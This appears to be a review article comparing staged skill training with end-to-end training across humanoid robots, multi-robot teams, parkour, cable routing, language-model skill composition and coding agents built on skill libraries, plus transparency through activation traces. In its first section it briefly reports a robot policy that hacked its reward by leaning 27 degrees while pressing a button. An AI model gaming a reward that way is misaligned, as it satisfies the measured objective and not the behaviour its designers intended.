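SkillBlender met the standard on all eight tasks, while the end-to-end policy met it on five. The two were about equally accurate on the three easiest tasks and on lifting and carrying a package, but the end-to-end policy did much worse on moving a box between tables, which requires several steps in the right order. An arbiter that selected one behaviour at a time failed every task, because a robot that can only walk or reach at any given moment cannot hold a box while it walks.

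The end-to-end policy also moved more strangely, leaning by an average of 27 degrees while pressing the button, compared with about 2 degrees for SkillBlender. Kuang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the policy earned the reward in a way the designers did not want. But the frozen behaviours had been trained with detailed rewards for gait and movement that the end-to-end policy never received. The comparison also leaves out the training of the four behaviours. It shows that each new task needs very little reward design once somebody has tuned a set of behaviours, but not that an end-to-end policy would still lean if its designers took the same trouble over its reward.

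Two of the ablations (tests with one component removed or replaced) help to explain where the benefit comes from. Removing either walking or reaching raised the error in package carrying from 1.3 cm to more than 35 cm, so the robot needed both. Kuang and colleagues also replaced the four behaviours with a single frozen policy that had learned to copy whole-body human movements, and the arbiter sent movement goals to that policy. This version met the standard on all three tasks they tried, although the robot leaned much more. For these tasks, a general-purpose frozen controller was enough, and dividing it into named behaviours mainly improved the robot's posture.

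The results also depended on the robot's body. The error in moving a box between tables was under 1 cm on the H1, but more than 30 cm on the smaller Unitree G1 and on the H1-2, a later version of the H1. Kuang and colleagues attribute the difficulty mostly to an extra joint in each ankle, which makes these robots less stable.

The hardware results were much more limited. A real H1 performed the reaching and squatting behaviours repeatedly, but none of the eight task policies ran on it. Those policies need the objects' exact positions, which the simulator provides. When the simulated robot received low-resolution camera images instead, neither SkillBlender nor the end-to-end methods learned to push the box to its target.

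### Teams of humanoids

Hu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MASkillBlender*, extended the method to teams of two or three simulated robots. They downloaded the frozen H1 behaviours from the SkillBlender project and trained only a new arbiter. Each robot runs its own copy, which receives the robot's body readings and information about its part of the task. The robots share one reward. Training also uses a value network that receives the state of the whole team, but the robots do not need this network afterwards.

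Training robots in teams takes a lot of computation because every simulation contains more bodies. Hu and colleagues reduced this computation by reusing recordings, which is possible because the robots are identical. If robot A lifted the left side of a box while robot B lifted the right, the reverse could equally have happened, so the training program can swap the two robots in the recording and use it again. Two robots give two orderings of each recorded step, and three give six. Hu and colleagues proved that a swapped sample changes the shared policy in the same direction as the original.

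They compared the method with two others. One used the same behaviours but had a single central arbiter that controlled all the robots. The other was TeamHOI, also from 2026, which has no separate behaviours. It trains one transformer network end to end to control a robot's joints directly, with extra reward for moving like people in recordings. The table gives success rates over 50 simulated attempts.

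| Task | MASkillBlender | Without swapped samples | Central arbiter | TeamHOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots carry a large box | 100% | 6% | 98% | 96% |
| Two robots push a heavy box | 86% | 76% | 84% | 78% |
| Three robots walk to targets without colliding | 100% | 86% | 10% | Did not learn the task |

On the carrying task, MASkillBlender and TeamHOI differed by only two attempts out of 50. Hu and colleagues trained each method only twice and tested the best policy, so the small gaps in the first two rows mean little. Without the swapped samples, however, the staged method almost always failed to carry the box, while TeamHOI nearly always succeeded. So frozen behaviours alone did not give the staged method its advantage on this task.

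The walking task has a large gap but involves no blending. The robots used only the walking behaviour, and the softmax gives a lone behaviour a weight of 1 on every joint, so the arbiter only had to steer. The central arbiter's 10% success rate also partly reflects a strict standard, because every robot had to stop within 3 cm of its target. On average, the robot furthest from its target missed by 4.3 cm.

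Hu and colleagues also had to adapt TeamHOI, which was built for a simplified humanoid with 28 joints. They transferred the recorded human motions to the H1 and replaced the original task rewards with their own. These changes may have reduced TeamHOI's performance. Training TeamHOI on the carrying task took about 60 hours, compared with 50 for MASkillBlender, but the 50 hours do not include the time spent on the downloaded behaviours.

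A further test gives better evidence that the behaviours can be reused. In training, both robots had started next to the box, so Hu and colleagues tried starting them at unequal distances from it. Each robot used the walking behaviour to reach the box, and the first to arrive used the squatting behaviour to stay steady while it waited for the other. The trained team policy then took over. This required no new training, although the order of the steps was fixed in advance.

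All of these results come from simulation, not real robots. When Hu and colleagues added position errors of up to 2 cm and control delays of up to 20 milliseconds, the success rate fell, but was still 92% for carrying and 74% for pushing. In a second simulator with different physics software, the robots carried the box successfully in 92% of episodes after some additional training.

### Earlier results on real robots

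Some older systems have stronger results on physical robots. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion*, trained one policy to get a four-legged robot up after a fall and another to make it trot. They used these two policies to initialise eight "expert" networks, then trained all eight together with an arbiter, so the original behaviours could still change.

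The arbiter in this system averages the experts' parameters instead of their actions. If θᵢ contains all the parameters of expert i and αᵢ is its current weight, the robot acts at each time step using a new network with parameters

θ = Σᵢ αᵢθᵢ

A neural network's output is not proportional to its parameters, so the new network can produce a command that differs from any average of the experts' commands. The method works only if all the experts have the same layout. When Yang and colleagues averaged the commands instead, using the same pre-trained experts and training procedure, some of the experts degenerated and the robot turned unevenly.

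The second stage produced abilities that neither original policy had, including turning on the spot. The trained network ran on Jueying, a real robot weighing about 40 kg. When the robot tripped while following a moving target, it recovered its posture in about half a second on average and was trotting again about 0.4 seconds later. It also got up and kept walking after falling on a grassy slope. These demonstrations covered only a handful of runs, too few to measure the robot's reliability.

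Further training also changed what the experts did, giving each of the eight a main role, such as turning right or rolling the robot off its back. Yang and colleagues did not assign these roles but inferred them afterwards from how strongly the arbiter activated each expert during different movements.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Stage Cable Routing through Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, ran all their tests on a real robot arm, which had to press a cable into one to four clips. The arm had four behaviours. It learned one of them, inserting the cable into a clip, from 1,442 demonstrations, about 600 of which began with a failed or badly placed insertion and showed how to recover. The other three were ordinary programs for picking up the cable, pulling it into a better shape and moving on to the next clip. The arbiter, which selected among the four behaviours, learned from about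 250 demonstrations in which a person chose each step on a keyboard.

The insertion behaviour succeeded in only 46% of attempts. People controlling the arm remotely managed about 60%. With the arbiter, the arm completed 19 of 24 trials with one clip, 14 of 24 with two and 12 of 24 with three. Luo and colleagues argue that success does not fall exponentially as clips are added, but their own figures fit an exponential fall almost exactly. If each clip succeeded independently 79% of the time, the arm would complete three clips in

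0.79³ ≈ 0.49

of trials, and it completed 50%. The arbiter's real contribution was to retry. It could attempt an insertion again or rearrange the cable first, which raised the success rate for one clip from 46% to 79%, although the two tests began from different cable positions. At 46% per clip, the arm would have completed three clips only about 10% of the time.

Choosing when to retry was difficult. A hand-written program that tried each clip twice completed only 5 of 24 trials with three clips. The learned arbiter also needed a record of its recent choices. Without one, it failed all 24 trials, because after finishing a clip it kept selecting the move to the next one and never picked up the cable again. Colombetti and Dorigo described this limit of purely reactive agents in 1994.

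A person adapted the arbiter to each new arrangement in only ten trials, by watching the arm and correcting the arbiter's choices, without changing the low-level behaviours. These corrections raised the success rate from 50% to 85% on arrangements similar to those in training, and from 20% to 50% on three more unusual ones. With a fourth clip, which the arbiter's original training had never included, the arm went from no successes in ten trials to two.

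Three end-to-end imitation policies failed all 24 trials with three clips. Two of them were designed to handle common problems in imitation learning, such as demonstrators solving the same task in different ways. But the staged system had much more help. Its insertion behaviour had its own 1,442 demonstrations, while at least two of the end-to-end policies learned only from recordings of the whole task. These policies also had to learn to find and grasp the cable, which the staged system did with a program that detected coloured marks on it.

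### Choosing how to cross an obstacle course

*ANYmal Parkour* (Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) used staged training for a task in which the route matters as much as the movements. The robot, ANYmal, has four legs and weighs about 55 kg. In simulation, it learned five behaviours separately: walking over rough ground, jumping across gaps up to a metre wide, climbing onto boxes up to a metre high, climbing down from them, and crouching. For each behaviour, it learned to reach a given position, facing a given direction, within a given time.

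The arbiter, which Hoeller and colleagues call the navigation policy, selects one behaviour and sends it these three commands. It uses a compact description of the surroundings, which another network produces from camera and laser measurements. Because the arbiter trained with the finished behaviours, it learned what they could not do. The robot usually climbed straight onto a low box, but when a box was too high, it went round and reached the top by way of lower boxes.

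In simulation, the robot completed 96% to 98% of its runs on three kinds of course. Hoeller and colleagues compared this with a sequence of behaviours and targets that a person planned for each course. The plans worked in 95% of runs on one course but in only 61% and 75% on the other two, where the behaviours needed more frequent adjustment. This is good evidence for learning the arbiter, but it does not show whether a single network would have done better.

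The same networks then controlled the real robot without retraining. It crossed several obstacles in a row at up to 2 metres per second, adapted when people pulled obstacles away, and stood up and finished the course after falling off a box. No task policy in SkillBlender or MASkillBlender has yet achieved as demanding a result on hardware.

Changing one of the system's eight networks could mean retraining others. The navigation policy worked only with the behaviours and perception network it had trained with, and a behaviour that moved the robot in a new way could require a new perception network. Freezing a behaviour prevents later training from changing it, but engineers still cannot replace it freely. Hoeller and colleagues suggest that training the parts together might become necessary.

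### Merging the behaviours into one network

*Parkour in the Wild* (2025) also trains separate behaviours first, but then combines them into a single network. It uses the five behaviours from the earlier parkour system and adds four more, for low walls, stepping stones, narrow beams and piles of boulders. Each behaviour needed its own curriculum, reward and training procedure, and training for low walls started from the parameters of the climbing behaviour. The second stage distils all nine behaviours into one policy and fine-tunes it by reinforcement learning.

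In the simplest form of distillation, the trained behaviours act as teachers. For each state s, the training program asks the suitable behaviour bₖ what it would do, and adjusts the new policy π to make

‖π(s) − bₖ(s)‖²

as small as possible on average. On a stepping-stone course, for example, k would be the stepping-stone behaviour. The program has to know which teacher to ask during training, but the finished policy receives no such label and has to recognise the situation from its own inputs.

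Copying the teachers may not teach a policy to switch between behaviours, which is why the merged network in *Light-Loco-Parkour* needed further training. Fine-tuning also lets the network improve on the behaviours it copied, whereas an arbiter that leaves them frozen can improve only how they are combined.

*Learning agile soccer skills for a bipedal robot with deep reinforcement learning* (Haarnoja et al., 2024) describes how DeepMind trained miniature humanoid robots to play soccer in stages. DeepMind first trained one policy to get up from the ground and another to score goals against a weak opponent. A single new policy then learned to imitate both while playing simulated matches against earlier versions of itself. As it improved, it relied less on the first two policies. The new policy then controlled real robots in one-against-one matches without further training.

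Compared with a hand-written controller, the physical robot walked 181% faster, turned 302% faster, kicked the ball 34% faster and took 63% less time to get up. These improvements are large, but they don't show whether distillation works better than an arbiter, or staged training better than end-to-end training.

Distillation lets the robot run one network instead of several, with no hand-off between policies, and that network can use what it learns about balance across all the movements. The disadvantage is that the finished agent has no arbiter, so there are no arbiter weights to record. Engineers can keep the original behaviours for testing or for teaching another network, but these are no longer parts of the agent. If engineers improve the climbing teacher, the robot won't climb any better until they retrain the merged network.

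### Where single networks compete

The experiments with simulated humanoids compare staged training most directly with current end-to-end training. A single network trained end to end does about as well on short tasks in which the reward guides the robot steadily towards the goal, such as reaching a point or lifting a package. Staged training is most clearly ahead when the robot has to coordinate its whole body through several steps and the reward gives little guidance on how to do it. Recorded human movement can provide some of the same guidance as staged training, which may be why TeamHOI came so close to MASkillBlender on carrying and pushing.

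Researchers can now train parkour behaviours separately and then merge them into one network, as in *Parkour in the Wild* and *Light-Loco-Parkour*. The roboticist Marco Hutter worked on both *ANYmal Parkour*, which has a separate navigation policy, and *Parkour in the Wild*, which distils the behaviours into one. This suggests separate training remains useful for learning difficult movements even when researchers prefer to run a single policy on the finished robot.

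Vision-language-action models, another alternative to staged training, are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They are usually trained on demonstrations of many tasks. None of the experiments described here includes one, so they cannot show whether staged training does better or worse. The two approaches have also focused on different problems. A vision-language-action model has to recognise objects and interpret instructions, while SkillBlender and MASkillBlender receive object positions from the simulator and train a separate arbiter for each task. The cable-routing arm did work from camera images on real hardware, but the end-to-end policies it outperformed date from 2023 or earlier and learned from a few hundred demonstrations of a single task.

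## Does the same order of training work for language-model agents?

Language models can learn elementary skills first and their combination second, but training on the elementary skills alone rarely teaches a model to combine them. The second stage has worked best when it included problems that require several skills at once. The order of training used in robotics therefore also works for language models, although most of the robotics architecture does not transfer.

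A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an agent built on one acts by writing, for instance, a program or a request to other software. Researchers usually train the elementary skills and their combination into the same network, so no separate arbiter chooses between skills. The model selects the next skill as it writes out its reasoning. No parameters are frozen, so the second stage can change those behind the elementary skills. Researchers can't take out one skill and test it alone, as Kuang and colleagues could with their humanoid's walking behaviour.

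The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, which resembles behaviour cloning: training makes correct written solutions more probable. The second stage is often reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the better answers in the group more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p gets at least one correct answer in 16 attempts with probability

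1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If an agent has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 56% for p = 0.05 but only 1.6% for p = 0.001. Elementary skills can help a language-model agent in the same way that trained behaviours help a robot, by making the first success likely enough to learn from.

### Composing functions with meaningless names

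In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this order on 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by removing its vowels or shuffling it in a fixed way. Each function had a meaningless name such as func_16, so the model could not guess from its name what it did.

In stage one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model, received the definition of a function and worked out its output for a given string. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorise what each function's name meant. In stage two, the model saw only the names. It practised with one group of functions and was tested on compositions it had never practised, built from the other group.

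| Stage two | Test with two functions | Test with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The first model reached about 90% on single functions, so it had the elementary skill. The second repeatedly generated solutions to problems with pairs of functions and was fine-tuned on the correct ones. Only the third learned to compose functions well, and it also solved about 15% of problems with four functions.

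Accuracy still fell faster than it would have if errors on each function were independent. In that case, 64% on pairs would mean 80% per function, and the model should have solved 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the problems with three functions. One possible reason is that some functions lengthen the string, whereas stage one used strings of three to ten characters.

The errors also changed. On three-function problems, more than half of the responses from the other two models in the table left out the composition, for instance by applying only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in an individual function.

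Reinforcement learning might only make a model more likely to give answers it could already produce occasionally. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If that is all training does, the model from before training should catch up as k grows. It did on easy problems, but on problems with five functions, the lead of a model that had practised on single functions and pairs grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024.

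This model's practice at composing functions also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned elementary Countdown skills solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding pairs of functions to the training raised it to 35%. The same string training did not help a model that had not learned the elementary Countdown skills.

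### Combining recall with reading

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to ordinary use of a language model. The composite task required two elementary skills, recalling facts learned in training and using new facts supplied in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a publication's new chief editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner. The model then has to recall who the partner is and what they do. The researchers invented the people and their biographies so that the model could not have seen them before.

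They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model, either on the two elementary skills or directly on composite questions, then tested both versions on composite questions of three kinds:

| Supervised training | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | At least one new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elementary skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Composite questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

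"Business partner" and "occupation" are relations, and a new relation is one that no training question had used. Direct training on the composite task did far better on familiar relations but worse on new ones. (An appendix to the paper gives 7.8% instead of 18.4% for what seems to be the same test, which would make the drop steeper.)

Cheng and colleagues then added reinforcement learning on composite questions. In their first comparison, one model received supervised training on between 10% and 90% of the composite questions and reinforcement learning on the rest. The other learned the elementary skills from about 91,000 questions, then received the same reinforcement learning. The model that began with elementary skills improved greatly at every split, while the other barely improved. The other model did finish slightly ahead on familiar relations when its supervised training used more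 than 70% of the composite questions, but it still did poorly on new ones.

In that comparison, the two models had equal amounts of supervised data only near the 50% split. A second comparison set aside about 90,000 composite questions for reinforcement learning and gave both models the same number of supervised questions, with the same mix of short and long chains of facts. The elementary-first model did better at every supervised dataset size, starting from about 18,000 questions. This is good evidence that its advantage did not come from having more data.

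Cheng and colleagues also compared models with similar starting scores. They trained some models on 10% or 20% of the composite questions, which brought those models to about the same accuracy as the elementary-first model. All the models then practised on the same 12,800 composite questions. The elementary-first model nearly doubled its score, while the others hardly improved. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well either.

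Pass@k followed the same pattern. After reinforcement learning, the elementary-first model stayed well ahead of its earlier version at up to 512 attempts, while the composite-first model's earlier version caught up by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new combinations of skills when the model has both elementary skills, and otherwise only amplifies what it can already do.

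That conclusion is somewhat too strong. A gap at 512 attempts shows that the earlier model would rarely find certain answers, not that it never could. Before any reinforcement learning, the elementary-first model already answered 24% to 35% of composite questions correctly, so there were correct answers to reinforce. Its elementary questions also required chains of two to five facts, so it had already practised chaining facts within each source. The second stage had to teach it to chain them across sources.

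### When practice on the parts is not enough

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning on elementary tasks with the same kind of training on composite ones. The tasks involved data structures such as arrays and search trees. An elementary task was a single operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of a list. A composite task was a series of insertions and deletions, after which the model had to give the final state.

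Both versions of the main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained for 30 steps with 128 problems per step. They trained on problem lengths of 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths of up to 30. Practice on elementary tasks often improved performance on those tasks but gave little or no improvement on composite tasks that mixed insertions and deletions. Practice on composite tasks improved performance on them and worked about as well as elementary practice on the elementary tasks. Two models from other families showed the same asymmetry on mixed operations.

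The difference between elementary and composite practice was largest when the model had to split an array into parts, process each part and merge the results. Both versions of the model almost always got the single operations right, but with elementary practice, accuracy on the whole task fell to nearly zero. Composite practice led to much better results, though accuracy still fell as the arrays grew. The structure of the combination also affected learning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models learning Countdown mastered shallow, balanced calculations before deep, lopsided ones.

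A composite problem with eight operations exercises the elementary skills eight times, so training on composite problems gives a model more practice in the same number of steps. That extra practice might explain part of the gain, but it would not easily explain why a model that was nearly perfect at single operations failed to combine them.

He and colleagues explain the failure with a bound on the probability of getting a composite task wrong:

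P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on elementary tasks, and C measures how poorly elementary practice covers the situations that arise during the composite task. Suppose the model starts with an empty list, inserts 20 numbers one at a time, and always gets only the last insertion wrong. Its error rate is 5% on an elementary test that samples the 20 situations equally, but it fails the composite task every time. In this example C is 20, and 20 × 0.05 = 1. Robots have a similar difficulty when they switch from one behaviour to the next.

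Transfer from a composite task to its first step is easier than transfer in the other direction, because the composite task includes that step. If an error in the first step always ruins the result, the model cannot get that step wrong more often than it gets the whole task wrong.

### Where the findings agree and where they conflict

He and colleagues trained each model on either elementary or composite tasks, never on one and then the other. They therefore tested what happens when the second stage is missing, and the asymmetry is not an argument against staged training itself. Yuan and colleagues got the same result when they limited reinforcement learning to single functions. *OMEGA* (2025) also reports it for mathematics, where models often exceeded 69% on isolated skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed on problems that needed two of them together.

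*Composition-RL* (2026) also supports training on composite problems. It joined reasoning problems so that the answer to one supplied a value for the next. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with four billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with thirty billion.

It is less clear whether a separate elementary stage is necessary. Qwen3's original training probably included arrays and search trees, so composite practice could improve operations it could already partly perform. Llama could not have learned what func_16 did before being trained on it. Even with unfamiliar functions like this, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* found that reinforcement learning on composite examples gave the same accuracy on elementary tasks as direct training on those tasks. Yuan and colleagues claim only that having the elementary skills is enough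 for reinforcement learning to teach composition, not that those skills must come first.

The evidence conflicts on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills without earlier examples of them combined. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning helped if the earlier supervised examples had included chains of two. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further and argue that supervised training creates the ability to combine skills, and that reinforcement learning maintains this ability but does not extend it to deeper combinations. They found that a small set of examples with no shortcut to the answer worked better than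 a set ten times larger whose examples allowed one.

The difficulty of the first composite problems may account for some of this. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, whereas *Select and Improve* began reinforcement learning with longer chains. If early successes are too rare, training has little to reinforce. Neither study tested this, and it does not explain why Ma and Anand saw no gain in depth.

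### Robot programs built from a skill library

A skill library, which is a collection of finished programs, is closer to the separate behaviours of robotics. A language model can combine these programs by writing another program that calls them, and the new program serves as the arbiter. Voyager, an earlier agent that plays Minecraft, used a skill library together with feedback from the game and an automatic curriculum.

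Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, varied these factors one at a time. Their coding agents wrote programs for nine simulated manipulation tasks, in 631 configurations with about 28,000 simulated runs. After each attempt, an agent received a report and revised its program, but the language model itself did not change. The agents practised on four layouts of each task, and the researchers tested the programs on ten others.

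The library had 30 general skills, such as finding an object, grasping it or planning a path. In the comparison of models, the agents also received parts of a human-written solution to each task. They could copy a skill's code into their own program and edit it, so a skill stayed frozen only if the agent didn't change its copy.

Each agent attempted five tasks, with five independent runs per task. To see how each agent used the library, Chen and colleagues compared every line of its first program with the code it had received, and counted a line as new if it matched none of that code.

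| Model | First program succeeds | After two revisions | New code in first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | 45% | 74% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% | 4–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 4–7% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 46% | 4–7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 38% | 44% | 4–7% |

The human-written programs succeeded in 82% of cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that expert skills limit weaker models, which mostly recombine what they receive, but give stronger models a basis for new solutions. "Weaker" here means worse at improving these robot programs, and the weaker models include GPT-6 Astra, although the paper cites it as an example of how capable coding agents have become.

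The table shows an association between new code and later improvement, but it does not establish that one caused the other, since a model that understands the task better may both write new code and improve more. Small differences also mean little. Opus 5 scored higher at a lower effort setting (81%) than at extra-high effort, and the score after two revisions is the best test score up to that point, which favours agents with variable results.

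### Feedback for each skill

In the feedback experiment, Opus 5 had the general skills but no human-written solutions. Agents in all conditions started from the same programs, which succeeded in 3% of cases, and could revise them up to five times. Results on a separate set of five layouts determined which version to keep. Depending on the condition, the feedback report gave the outcome of the whole episode, of every robot movement, or of every skill, including what the skill returned.

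| Task | Feedback per episode | Feedback per motion | Feedback per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool hanging | 7% | 45% | 90% |
| Syringe packing | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Gear meshing | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| USB-C insertion | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Cable routing | 17% | 0% | 27% |
| Average | 25% | 36% | 52% |

When the robot failed to hang a wrench on a hook, the agent with per-episode feedback kept changing the final reaching movement. The mistake came earlier, when the program estimated the position of the wrench's ring incorrectly. Reports on each movement could show that the motion had gone wrong, but they left out perception. Reports on each named skill included the faulty estimate, so the agent could locate the error and correct it.

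Tool hanging accounts for a large part of the average. Without it, the three results would be about 29%, 34% and 42%. Per-episode feedback was best for packing syringes, because a syringe lying across the opening already shows what went wrong. The ten test layouts are not fully independent, since a program for gear meshing or USB-C insertion usually solved all of them or none. Some reference runs for syringes and gears used an earlier scoring rule, so the differences on those two tasks are less certain.

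The best reports also described geometry in detail. In a related experiment, agents that learned only the outcome reached 19%. Adding object positions in room coordinates raised this to 30%, and giving the positions relative to the objects instead raised it to 40%. Labelling useful parts, such as the ring of the wrench, brought the result to the same 52%. The agents could have calculated the relative positions from the room coordinates, but they often failed to.

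### From exact positions to camera images

Chen and colleagues also tested a curriculum that made perception easy at first. The agents began with exact object positions from the simulator, then had to revise their programs to work from colour and depth images. A control group used images from the start. The experiment covered seven tasks, with three runs each. Fable 5.1 wrote the programs for the first four tasks in the table, and Opus 5 wrote those for the other three.

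| Task | With the curriculum | Images from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Threading | 86% | 2% |
| Mug cleanup | 93% | 77% |
| Coffee | 76% | 64% |
| Kitchen | 33% | 62% |
| USB-C insertion | 31% | 16% |
| Gear meshing | 33% | 40% |
| Tool hanging | 16% | 63% |

The average across all seven tasks was 52% with the curriculum and 46% without it, but that advantage came entirely from one task, threading. Across the other six, the average was 47% with the curriculum and about 54% without it.

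The curriculum helped when the agent found a method that still worked with images. It could then use the second phase to correct errors in perception. In the kitchen task, the agent settled on a grasp that needed more precision than the images could provide. In tool hanging, the agent succeeded less than 10% of the time even with exact positions, so it started the second phase with a poor program.

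The agents could rewrite everything but mostly patched their existing programs. These contained 12.0 skills on average after the first phase and 12.7 after the second, compared with 16.1 for programs written from images throughout. In robot soccer, Whiteson and colleagues improved on frozen behaviours by letting them keep learning in the full game, but for these coding agents, being allowed to change the earlier work was often not enough.

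## What can a person see in a staged agent that an end-to-end policy hides?

A staged agent can show at every moment which of its behaviours is in control, but an end-to-end policy cannot, because it has no separately trained parts. A person who knows that a robot is avoiding an obstacle still doesn't know why it started to, how it works out its steering, or what it will do next. Designers have to add something to the agent to explain these things, and very few researchers have tested whether such additions help people understand it better.

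### Four questions about one agent

"Transparency" can mean several kinds of knowledge about an agent, and an agent can provide one without the others. The table assumes the usual staged agent, in which the arbiter and the behaviours are all neural networks.

| What a person wants to know | What the agent provides | What a full answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which behaviour is active? | The arbiter's weights | Nothing more |
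| Why did the arbiter choose it? | The arbiter's inputs and outputs | An arbiter with a readable rule, or tests that change its inputs |
| How does the behaviour compute its action? | A network with a known task | A behaviour with a readable formula |
| What will the agent do next? | No direct answer | Information about what could follow, tested on people |

When an agent selects one behaviour at a time, a person can see what is active from that behaviour's name. Blended behaviours are harder to read, and few people could follow SkillBlender's 38 joint weights on a screen. Designers can summarise the weights, as in MIND, where each behaviour has a single influence value.

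*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts hierarchical policies as one kind of interpretable policy and includes methods that show the user the agent's current sub-goal. The sub-goal describes the top of the hierarchy well, but not the lower levels. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) point out that pre-trained skills are still hard to interpret when they are neural networks.

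An engineer can investigate a neural arbiter by changing one input at a time, for example by moving a chair in simulation until the arbiter selects a different behaviour. The same test works on an end-to-end policy, but it produces a slightly different motor command, which the engineer still has to interpret.

Predicting what the agent will do next is harder, because a termination function shows how long the current behaviour is likely to last but not which one will replace it.

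### Tracing a collision

Suppose the cup robot from the first section uses selection, and its arbiter gives control to the behaviour with the highest score. The robot hits a chair on its way to the cup. The table is an invented log of the last few seconds. The scores and the name of the behaviour in control make up the activation trace, and the other columns come from the robot's ordinary records. Negative steering means left.

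| Time | Distance to chair | Score for approaching | Score for avoiding | In control | Speed | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.6 m | 0.93 | 0.05 | Approaching | 0.6 m/s | +0.1 |
| 0.5 s | 1.3 m | 0.88 | 0.10 | Approaching | 0.6 m/s | +0.1 |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 m | 0.64 | 0.34 | Approaching | 0.6 m/s | +0.1 |
| 1.5 s | 0.7 m | 0.21 | 0.77 | Avoiding | 0.6 m/s | −0.8 |
| 2.0 s | 0.4 m | 0.05 | 0.94 | Avoiding | 0.6 m/s | −0.8 |
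| 2.5 s | 0.1 m | 0.02 | 0.97 | Avoiding | 0.6 m/s | −0.8 |

If the approach behaviour had still been in control when the robot hit the chair, the engineer would suspect that the arbiter had selected the wrong behaviour. To check, they could restart the simulation from an earlier row with avoidance in control. If the robot then missed the chair, the arbiter was at fault.

In this log, however, avoidance was in control for the last second and steered hard left throughout. That leaves two possible faults, the behaviour or the hand-off to it. Because the avoidance behaviour is frozen, the engineer can take the same policy out of the robot and test it alone. Suppose its training only included starting speeds up to 0.3 m/s. If it hits a chair 0.7 metres away even when it starts at 0.3 m/s, the behaviour is at fault. If it clears the chair at that speed but fails from the state recorded at 1.5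 seconds, when the robot was moving at 0.6 m/s, the hand-off is at fault.

Each diagnosis suggests a different repair: retraining the avoidance behaviour on its own task, retraining the arbiter, or training avoidance from faster starting states. The diagnoses overlap somewhat, so the trace narrows the choice of repair but does not always identify a single one. For example, an arbiter that switched at 1.0 metres might also have prevented this collision.

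The log also has to include each part's input. If a faulty sensor had reported the chair as two metres away, the arbiter's sensible choice would look like a mistake without that record. Chen and colleagues' coding agents benefited from the same kind of detail when reports on each skill included its faulty estimates.

If a robot with an end-to-end policy had the same collision, the engineer would have the sensor readings, motor commands and network parameters. They could replay the episode and move the chair to see whether the steering responds. If the algorithm had also trained a value network, they could check whether its estimate fell as the robot approached the chair. They could find out when the collision became inevitable and which inputs affected the steering. But if the robot turned too late, the engineer couldn't tell from the log whether it had decided too late to avoid the chair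 or was bad at avoiding it. The usual fix would be to train the policy more with chairs, which changes the whole network, so the engineer would have to test everything again.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson report in *Robot transparency* that designers have difficulty working out the behaviour of their own robots just by observing them, so watching a robot is a poor substitute for reading its trace.

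The engineer could also train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the end-to-end policy, and then read that model. Akrour and colleagues give two reasons to distrust this. Small differences between the policy and its imitation lead to different states, where the two differ further, so the error grows with the length of the task. The simpler model may also be unable to carry out the original strategy. If the network makes a robot run, the simpler model may only be able to make it crawl, and the engineer would learn little from it about how the network makes the robot run.

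### Experts and arbiters with readable formulas

The alternative is to make the agent itself readable. Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025), in *SMoSE*, built agents from eight small policies, called experts, and a router, which is an arbiter that selects one expert at every step. Each expert calculates every motor command as a weighted sum of the sensor readings, with no hidden layers. The router calculates a score for each expert in the same way:

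Sₘ = Θₘ · s  and  aₘ = θₘ · s

Here, s is the list of sensor readings, Sₘ is the score of expert m, aₘ is the action that expert outputs, and Θₘ and θₘ are learned weights. The agent takes the action of the expert with the highest score.

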